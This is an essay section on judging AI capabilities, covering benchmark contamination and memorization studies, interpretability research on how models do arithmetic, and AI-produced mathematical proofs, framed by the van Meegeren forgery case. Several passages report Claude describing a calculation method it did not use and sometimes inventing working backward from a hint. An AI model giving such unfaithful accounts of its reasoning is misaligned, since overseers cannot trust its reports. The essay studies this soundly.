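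OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. Another 26 had tests for things the description didn't specify, and the remaining seven had other faults.

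The 138 problems were not a random sample, because flawed problems are the ones a good model will often fail, so the audit doesn't show that 59.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. But 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If no honest solver could pass any of the 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that.

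The flaws also helped reveal the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new setting called edit_only, which a programmer working only from the description would have had no reason to add. The model's written reasoning included a correct guess that this setting had arrived in about version 4.1 of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and one of OpenAI's own models about every problem. GPT-5 was given the reference repair and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or their repairs.

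The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorization. GPT-5.2 produced the right repair after receiving a phrase saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, but a programmer who knew the project might have written much the same line. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number and reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code, which is much harder to explain without memorization.

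These models may never have seen the benchmark's own file. The repairs also appear in popular open-source projects, and AI developers commonly train on those projects' code and release notes. Knowing the repairs helps someone who works on those projects, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of how well a model repairs unfamiliar code. A model running as an agent could even find the answer during the test, because a project's recorded history includes the later repair. Epoch AI deletes that part of the history and blocks internet access when it runs the benchmark, which it now labels "Flawed".

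OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, so we can't tell from the audit how much of the 80.9% came from memory. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

### From a leak to a score

A simple way to correct for a leak is to mark every leaked question wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this for its four models across 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's falls only from 78.0 to 76.5.

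The corrected score doesn't estimate ERNIE's real ability, though. The researchers found that 96.3% of HumanEval had leaked, so its corrected score could not exceed 3.7%, even if it could have solved every problem without help. The correction shows how much of a score comes from questions that haven't leaked. To measure what a leak adds, researchers need two versions of a model that differ only in whether they saw the answers.

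Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, built such models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They added a chosen number of copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 problems, and its solutions to each model's training text, from none to 3,162. The training text had 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had about 6.9 billion tokens. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of that model's training text.

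With up to ten copies, the models still solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and with enough copies some models approached 100%. The researchers then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, or changed the numbers and kept the wording. In the listed results, which go up to 316 copies, the models scored between 0% and 0.04% on the altered problems. They had memorized the solutions without getting any better at mathematics.

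A leak could affect the probabilities a model assigned long before it affected the score. The researchers fitted the formula

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

to the results. L is the model's average error in predicting the tokens of the correct solutions, C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the error that would remain however much computation they used. C₀ and α describe how quickly the error falls. For models trained without the test, E was about 3.59. A single copy was enough to push nearly all the models below that limit, although it hardly changed how many problems they solved. A likelihood test might therefore correctly detect a leak that has added nothing to the score.

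The reason is that a solution may be hundreds of tokens long, and the model has to reproduce all of it. If the model has a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. For models trained on 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, to about the level of models that had never seen the test. In a multiple-choice test, the model needs to remember only one letter per question, so a much weaker memory could be enough.

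*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested short answers of this kind with 2,048 small programming tasks, half in Python and half in SQL, a language for searching databases. Each task has an arbitrary code and four possible values to insert into a program. A private list determines which value is right, and the task contains no clues to it, so a model that hasn't seen the list should guess correctly 25% of the time.

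Singh then trained two adapters for each model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour. Adapter A learned the answers to half the tasks and adapter B the answers to the other half. For each task, he compared the adapter that had seen the answer with the one that hadn't:

gain = average of (accuracy with the answer leaked − accuracy without it)

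Both sides of the comparison use the same tasks and equal amounts of training, so harder questions or extra practice can't explain the gain the way they might in the experiment with Arabic translations. He also tested reworded tasks, and tasks in which he had renamed the parts of the database or the input data.

| Model and language | Without leak | With leak | Gain in points | Gain when reworded | Gain when renamed |
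|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Rewording made almost no difference to the gains, whereas the gains on MATH had disappeared. One likely reason is that Singh's reworded tasks kept the same code and the same correct value, so a model that had learned to connect the two could ignore the rest of the task. His training encouraged this, because one of its two formats gave only the code and the four values. The MATH models had stored long passages, and a reworded problem apparently didn't prompt them to recall the right one. When the numbers changed, the stored answer would have been wrong even if they had recalled it.

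The size of the models may matter too. The largest MATH model had about a twentieth as many parameters as Mistral 7B, and without the leak it could solve almost none of the problems. A larger model might recognise a reworded problem or adapt a memorised solution. The experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this, since a Llama model trained on reworded GSM8K problems then solved the originals. But the two newer studies differ in several ways, so we can't tell from them which difference was decisive. Training a larger model on copies of MATH and then testing it on reworded problems would help show whether size matters.

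The gains of 3.2 to 10.7 points shouldn't be used to correct other scores. A model that remembered every answer would have gained 75 points, and the adapters had seen each answer many times. Singh appears to have run them at 28% to 44% of their full strength, and a different setting would probably have changed the gains. He trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, and he notes that the results don't estimate the average effect of leaks from the web.

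The effect of a leak also depends on what the model could do without it. Suppose a model can solve a share c of the questions by itself and remembers the answers to a share m, and that the two are unrelated. Its score is c + m(1 − c), so the leak adds

m(1 − c)

A model that remembers 20% of the answers gains 2 points if it could already solve 90% of the questions, but 12 points if it could solve 40%. The same leak can therefore change the ranking of two models even if both remember the same number of answers.

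Nobody knows either number for Soofi S. Its GPQA score rose by 11.1 points during training, but some of that rise was probably real progress. The consortium has released some of the versions of the model it saved during training. A team with enough computing power could start from one saved before the leaked questions were introduced, repeat the rest of the training without them, and compare the two final scores.

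## Looking beneath the surface

Repeating a model's training is expensive, and outsiders usually can't do it, but they can sometimes look inside the finished model and find out how it produces its answers. Paul Coremans's commission similarly looked beneath the surface of van Meegeren's pictures, which had convinced experts who judged them mainly by their surfaces.

### What the commission found

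Coremans did the technical work with Wiebo Froentjes, a chemist at the Dutch justice ministry, and Martin de Wild. The University of Bristol's *The Hans Van Meegeren Forgeries* says the tests covered a dozen paintings and various materials from van Meegeren's studio.

In a genuine old painting, the cracks on the surface match those in an X-ray image. Van Meegeren's pictures had many more cracks on the surface than in the X-rays, according to RKD, because he had produced the cracks in the new paint artificially. The X-rays also showed traces of lead white from the earlier pictures he had scraped off, according to Wei-lun Toh in *Chemistry World*.

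The faces also looked wrong under X-ray. Lead white blocks X-rays, so the parts of a face painted with a lot of it look pale in the image. In the X-ray of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, the lit side of the face stands out sharply from the shadow. The X-ray of St John in van Meegeren's *Last Supper* shows little difference between the two. Van Meegeren had imitated how light falls on a face in a Vermeer, but he had evidently distributed the paint differently.

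Oil paint normally takes many years to harden fully, so people took the hardness of Van Meegeren's paint as evidence that his pictures were old. The commission found traces of phenol-formaldehyde resin, the material of Bakelite, in all the paints it tested. The resin and several hours in the oven had hardened the paint.

Some of these findings don't depend on the reference set. The resin, like the lead-210 that chemists measured twenty years later, would count against the pictures even if no real Vermeer had survived. Two of the paintings contained traces of cobalt blue, a pigment that wasn't manufactured until the nineteenth century. The commission also found a strip of canvas that van Meegeren had cut off when he made the *Emmaus*. The strip matched the painting and connected it to him personally, which a modern material alone couldn't do.

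To interpret the contrast in a face, however, an examiner must know how a Vermeer face looks in an X-ray. *Girl with a Pearl Earring* was a safe choice for the comparison because the Mauritshuis had owned it since van Meegeren was a boy. If the commission had used the *Emmaus* as its example of a Vermeer, the other forgeries would probably have passed. Coremans also sent his X-rays to two specialists at Harvard's Fogg Museum. Large collections of X-rays came later. One radiologist examined more than 400 old pictures in Utrecht for a study published in 1967, and from the 1960s the Rembrandt Research Project gathered X-rays of Rembrandts from around the world.

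### Finding a mechanism and testing it

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Many layers contain thousands of neurons, simple units that each take in numbers and produce another number, called an activation. Researchers with access to the model can record every activation while it answers a question, but the activations have no labels showing what they represent.

One way to interpret a model's activations is with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from them, such as the last digit of a sum. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. But the model may not be using it, just as the old picture under a van Meegeren forgery contributes nothing to the new one on top.

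Researchers therefore also intervene on the model's internal activity. In ablation, they switch off some neurons, or set them to an average value, and see whether the model still gets the answer right. In activation patching, they replace some activations with the ones the model produced for a different question. If the answer changes in the way their explanation predicts, the explanation has passed a serious test. Coremans couldn't run a test like this, because he couldn't change one layer of a painting and have van Meegeren paint the rest again.

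*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is an early and very complete example, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It describes a small network trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 = 37, because the count starts again after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

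The model soon got all its training questions right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. To add a and b, it combines two rotations and then checks which answer c fits the total. It does this at five speeds of rotation. If all five count equally, the score for each possible answer is

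score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. An answer that is off by one scores about −2. With only a single slow rotation, k = 1, that wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, so the higher speeds help separate the scores of neighbouring numbers.

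The researchers then tested this explanation. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. When they instead removed the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than before. This is strong evidence that the network gets its answers this way.

The study also found that memorised answers and a general method can exist in the same network. The circular method developed gradually, while the score on new questions was still poor. The score rose sharply only when training removed the memorised answers. An examiner who tested the network just before that point would have concluded that it had only memorised answers, although it had already learned the method.

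### Subtraction by many small rules

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else on the web, and its method is messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters. For example, they ran a model on "226 − 68 =", then swapped in activations from an unrelated question such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time, and measured how much each swap moved the model away from the correct answer, 158.

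In Llama3-8B, this identified a circuit, meaning the part of the model mostly responsible for a particular task. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average values preserved 96% of the model's performance by the researchers' measure. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to get the sums right.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even. Together, such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 130 to 165. The first two both favour 158, 168 and 178, but of these only 158 is in the third neuron's range. In the real model, hundreds of neurons contribute, and each adds only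 a little to the score of the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict a model's answer but doesn't fully carry out the correct rule. A bag of heuristics is very different from Block's machine because no neuron stores the answer to a particular question.

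The ablation results fit this account. Accuracy started at 95%, and switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 points on the questions that rule applied to. The remaining rules could often still produce the answer. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same question lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

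The questions the model got wrong matched more of the heuristic neurons, on average, than the questions it got right, so its mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. But on the questions it got wrong, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, for instance because a neuron for even numbers had failed to respond to an even number.

The rules themselves warrant some caution, because the researchers wrote the list of possible rules after looking at the neurons and chose the threshold of overlap that counted as a match. They classified 91% of the important neurons this way and recognised no pattern in the rest. They admit that the categories reflect human ideas about numbers.

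A circuit that explains how a model answers one kind of question may not explain how it answers another. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier study that traced how a model moved the numbers in plain sums to the place where it calculated the answer. The same circuit failed when the sums appeared in word problems or computer code. Testing a model on plain sums such as "226 − 68 =" therefore only partly shows whether it can do arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

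### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The model's individual neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the model using 30 million "features", which more often correspond to a single idea, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped which features affected which others on the way to an answer.

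Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other worked out only the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding 6 and 9 that led to an answer ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got the answer. It said that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately, through training that rewarded predicting the right next token. The explanation is therefore poor evidence of the method Claude used, though it needn't be an attempt to deceive anyone.

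Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led there. Their method captures only part of what happens inside the model, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one, as they did for the two routes the model uses for addition. Still, an examiner shouldn't treat written working as a record of how a model reached its answer.

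Other results suggest that Claude had learned more than a collection of sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 and 9 feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Claude used the same arithmetic even though nobody had asked it to add, which is difficult to explain by stored answers to questions like "36 + 59".

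### Skipping the middle step

Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a geography question. Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned only that Dallas and Austin go together. The researchers found features for Texas and replaced them with features for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, so the middle step influenced the answer. But they also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which was active at the same time as the path through Texas.

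In other cases, models rely mostly on the direct path. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason in several steps, describes a study in which models formed an internal representation of the middle fact when they reasoned through the steps, but not when they took a shortcut. When the researchers excluded the shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

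Pan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent reasoning ability is "illusory". Their warning about test scores is fair, but the drop in scores alone doesn't prove that all the lost performance came from shortcuts. Questions without a shortcut may also tend to involve less familiar facts that are harder to recall.

The survey also covers contrary evidence. Several studies found that a model's early layers identify the middle fact and its later layers use it. Some failures happen because the first step finishes with too few layers left for the second. Researchers could correct many of these errors by feeding the result back into an earlier layer. A model that fails this way has both facts and the means to combine them, so a test that records only its final answer would underrate it.

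### One skull, two networks

A model can also give the right output for every possible input and still be badly organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network calculates a pixel's colour from its position, so running it on every position produces the whole picture.

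The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The site then made slightly altered versions of the networks behind those pictures, and over many generations this process produced a skull that nobody had set out to make. For the second network, the researchers took the same structure, gave it random parameters and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull, and its picture looks identical to the first.

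The researchers could also draw what each neuron contributed. In the bred network, the two sides of the skull share a computation from an early stage, and separate neurons handle parts such as the mouth and eyes. The trained network is a patchwork, and the symmetry of the skull appears only in the last layer. When the researchers varied one parameter at a time, the bred network produced skulls with wider mouths or a winking eye, while the trained one produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's skull an "imposter".

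But no question about this picture could expose the imposter, because the two networks produce matching output at every pixel. If the capability claimed is drawing this skull, both networks have it. The difference between them matters to someone who wants to build on the network, for instance by making it draw a different skull. Kumar and colleagues argue that it would also matter in large models, on subjects with little training data. This is plausible, but they have much less evidence for it. In their main example from a language model, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They tried each question three times.

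*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) shows a larger gap between prediction and explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the movements of planets. It predicted orbits very accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen, so it hadn't just memorised them. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

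They gave the model a small amount of new data and looked at how it generalised. A person who sees 2, 4, 8 and continues with 16 has assumed that the numbers double. Someone who continues with 14 has assumed that the gaps grow by two. In the same way, a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to predict the forces Newton's law gives. This model didn't, and when the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predicted forces, the program found a nonsensical law.

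This is good evidence that the model didn't discover gravity, but it doesn't make the predictions any less accurate. Kepler described the orbits of the planets in 1609, and Newton didn't publish the law that explains them until 1687. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, uses the two astronomers to distinguish a model that fits the shape of an orbit from one that captures its cause. According to the paper, the assumptions built into a model guide which of these it learns. An examiner could test whether the difference matters in practice by asking about a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round an orbit. A model that has learned only the usual shapes of orbits would probably get this wrong.

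### No genuine mechanism to compare with

A set of rules amounts to competence at a task if together they correctly answer every question the claim of competence covers, as a complete multiplication table does. So a model that uses a "bag of heuristics" may still be able to do arithmetic, though people often take the phrase to mean it can't. Even the circular method in the small network adds up five scores, none of which settles the answer alone. Llama3-8B's real weakness is that its rules sometimes produce the wrong number.

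Longer numbers should reveal the limits of such rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports on a small Llama model finetuned on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digits of the two numbers from the model's activations but could barely find the last digit of their sum. Improving this representation didn't stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than those in the training examples. That result limits what we can claim for the model much more clearly than the discovery of heuristics does. But as the paper points out, longer numbers test the model's ability to represent them as well as its ability to add them.

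People use heuristics too. Most adults have memorised the sums of single digits, and many would estimate 36 + 59 before working out the last digit. They can't observe their own brains doing this either, so when they explain how they did a quick mental sum, they may also be describing the method they were taught at school. If memorised sums and a wrong explanation proved that Claude couldn't add, they would prove the same about many people.

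Coremans could compare van Meegeren's faces with a face that Vermeer had certainly painted. For most skills, examiners of AI have no such reference. The school method of addition is a poor one for Llama3-8B, because the method works digit by digit and the model receives 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which receive each digit separately might work differently. Even addition on a clock has no single standard mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits, although it proposes a more abstract algorithm that they share. Kumar and colleagues could call one skull an imposter because they could compare its network with the bred one, and they point out that researchers usually study a network's internals without any such ideal.

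Examiners can at least compare a trained network with one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the scientists had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance. Similarly, if researchers compare 1,000 neurons with 20 possible rules, and 1% of comparisons match by chance, they will find 200 meaningless matches.

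Méloux and colleagues report that many interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Jones-Smith had used scribbles to expose the same weakness in the fractal test for Pollocks. An explanation of how a model adds numbers is much more convincing if the same method produces no such explanation for an untrained copy.

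### Giving up on full explanations

Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when the methods work, they are slow. Understanding one map took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, and current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. For years, it had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes translating a model's internal activity into text and using the results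 to monitor models. The team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025). Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock addition, co-wrote the paper.

The change doesn't mean that looking inside models has become less useful. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An examiner who reads only the written reasoning will therefore miss more of how such a model reached its answer.

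Some researchers think a full explanation is closer than this suggests. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire now believes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons can be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the hypothesis holds, finding mechanisms would be much easier, but knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough. Nikankin and colleagues could label nine-tenths of the important neurons in Llama3-8B, but they still had to switch neurons off to find out which ones produced the answer.

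## New work produced under observation

Only a few teams can look inside a leading model, but anyone who can use one can give it a new task and watch what it does. In 1945, the Dutch authorities similarly had van Meegeren paint a new picture while they watched.

### The last "Vermeer"

After six weeks in prison, van Meegeren moved to a house rented by the Dutch government. According to Essential Vermeer, he painted *Jesus Among the Doctors* there under police guard, with the materials and techniques he had used for his other forgeries. TIME, however, reported before the trial that he had painted it in his cell. According to King's College London, the court did not believe his confession until he made a forgery in front of officials and reporters. The new picture did not look like Vermeer's interiors, but it reminded Dutch experts of *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*, the biblical painting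 accepted as a Vermeer.

The painting showed that van Meegeren could produce a new biblical scene in the style of the disputed pictures. This counted against the original charge, which assumed that he had sold a genuine old master. But it couldn't show that he had painted any particular one of those pictures. The *Emmaus* had been famous for years by then, so a skilled painter could have learned to imitate it even if someone else had painted it. In 1951 the Brussels restorer Jean Decoen argued that the *Emmaus* and a *Last Supper* were real Vermeers, and that van Meegeren had used them as models for his forgeries.

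Answering Decoen required evidence linking van Meegeren to the individual canvases. The collector who owned the *Last Supper* had sued Coremans for calling it a forgery. When the case came back to court in 1958, Coremans produced a photograph of an old hunting scene that matched what an X-ray showed beneath the *Last Supper*. A witness confirmed that van Meegeren had bought the hunting scene in 1940.

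People who evaluate AI usually want to know what a model can do rather than what it did in the past, so a demonstration answers their question more directly, provided it is a good one.

### Conditions for a convincing demonstration

The task should be new, with no published answer. The examiner should record the number of attempts and all the help the model gets, including hints from people and papers it reads during the work. The examiner should also be able to check the result without judging its style. Van Meegeren's painting did well on all but the last of these conditions, since the composition was new and guards watched him paint. But experts had to judge by eye how closely it resembled the disputed pictures, and some of them had earlier accepted those pictures as Vermeers.

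Open problems in mathematics can meet all these conditions. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerned rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Such a rule was supposed to be reversible if a certain determinant, calculated from the rule's derivatives, is the same non-zero number everywhere. A counterexample is a specific set of polynomials, so anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which makes the rule impossible to reverse. Finding such polynomials may be very hard, but checking them doesn't depend on anyone's taste or authority.

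### An operator with no invariant subspace

Proofs are harder to check than formulas because a mistake in any step can go unnoticed. Anthropic therefore published its December 2026 solution of the invariant subspace problem with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones.

The problem concerns linear operators, which turn one vector, or list of numbers, into another. A subspace M is invariant under an operator T if T never moves a vector out of it:

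if x is in M, then Tx is in M

For complex vectors of a fixed finite length, an invariant subspace always exists. Every operator T has some vector v that it only rescales, so that Tv = λv for a number λ, and the line through v is invariant. Infinite lists are more difficult. The operator

T(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = (0, x₁, x₂, …)

moves every entry one place to the right and doesn't simply rescale any vector except zero. It still has an invariant subspace, because a list that begins with 0 still begins with 0 after the move.

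Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting most important for mathematical physics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A bounded operator can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains the limits of its own sequences. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such invariant subspace, but only on more general spaces.

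Claude's five-page paper gives a Hilbert space operator with no invariant subspace. It builds the operator as a limit of simpler ones made from larger and larger finite blocks, then assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the help the paper acknowledges. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

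OpenAI's construction was useful, but it did not contain the answer. It had solved an easier problem, about subspaces that are invariant under every operator that commutes with T. (Two operators commute if the order in which they act makes no difference.) OpenAI kept the blocks apart with projections P that commute with T. For any vector x, that gives

T(Px) = P(Tx)

so T keeps everything in the range of P inside that range, which is therefore an invariant subspace. Claude had to get rid of these subspaces, and it did so by linking copies of the same block with small perturbations.

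Recall can't explain this answer, because nobody had published a correct solution and the best-known attempts reached the opposite conclusion. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every such operator has an invariant subspace, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper in 2023 making the same claim. A model that repeated what it had read would have been more likely to answer yes.

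Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but no machine checks that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes small differences between the two versions, such as the kind of limit that produces the operator. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checking programs and went through the formal statement term by term. The formal statement does concern Hilbert spaces, not just a more general kind of space.

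The auditors also tried a version that should fail. They removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false because the linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form an invariant subspace that is always too small to be the whole space. Lean rejected this version. Jones-Smith's scribbles were the same kind of check on the fractal test, but they passed.

### Spheres that match, but not smoothly

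OpenAI's six papers of 4 December 2026 are about four-dimensional spheres. The standard four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space, just as an ordinary sphere is the surface of a ball in three. Two spaces have the same topology if there is a one-to-one matching between their points that is continuous in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to show that such a matching needn't be smooth in both directions. The function matches the number line with itself, but its inverse, the cube root, isn't smooth at zero because its tangent there is vertical.

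This causes no trouble on the number line, because the matching y = x is smooth both ways. An exotic sphere has the same topology as the standard sphere, but no matching between them is smooth both ways. An internal OpenAI model proved that exotic spheres exist in four dimensions, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

Nobody can try every possible matching, so the proofs use invariants. An invariant is a quantity or mathematical object that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, so a single difference rules out every smooth matching. The lead paper uses an invariant derived from a theory called Khovanov homology. The Lean proof uses a different method, which involves counting objects called monopoles, and establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also construct infinitely many exotic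 spheres, a result the Lean proof doesn't cover.

In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, the mathematician Kim Morrison (2026) writes that the proof by the first route follows a research programme Morrison had a hand in, and uses the "lasagna modules" that Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The model could have learned those tools from published papers, but not the proof, because nobody had one. This proof is therefore strong evidence that the model can carry a human programme through to a hard result, but weaker evidence that it could have invented the programme.

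### Who did the work

In November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code to verify it. A computer can use the code to check the proof, but the code doesn't separate his ideas from Claude's, so the proof is better evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone.

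Anthropic published a fuller record of an earlier partial result. Under the hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic reports that Claude raised the figure to 67.2% by combining recent papers with one from 2000, and it names those papers. Claude needed two sessions and 31 million output tokens. Anthropic also published Claude's own account of its method, but an examiner should treat that account with care because Claude has wrongly explained how it added 36 and 59.

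### The problems a model fails to solve

Companies announce the problems their models solve much more readily than the ones they fail on. This selective reporting matters less for a proof than for a leaderboard score. A company that tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits from luck, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how many attempts the company made.

Selective reporting does hide how reliable the model is. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

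1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A proof checker easily rejects a model's failed proofs, so the model can make many attempts. A lawyer who asks the same model for one contract has no such checker, so the contract is only as reliable as a single attempt.

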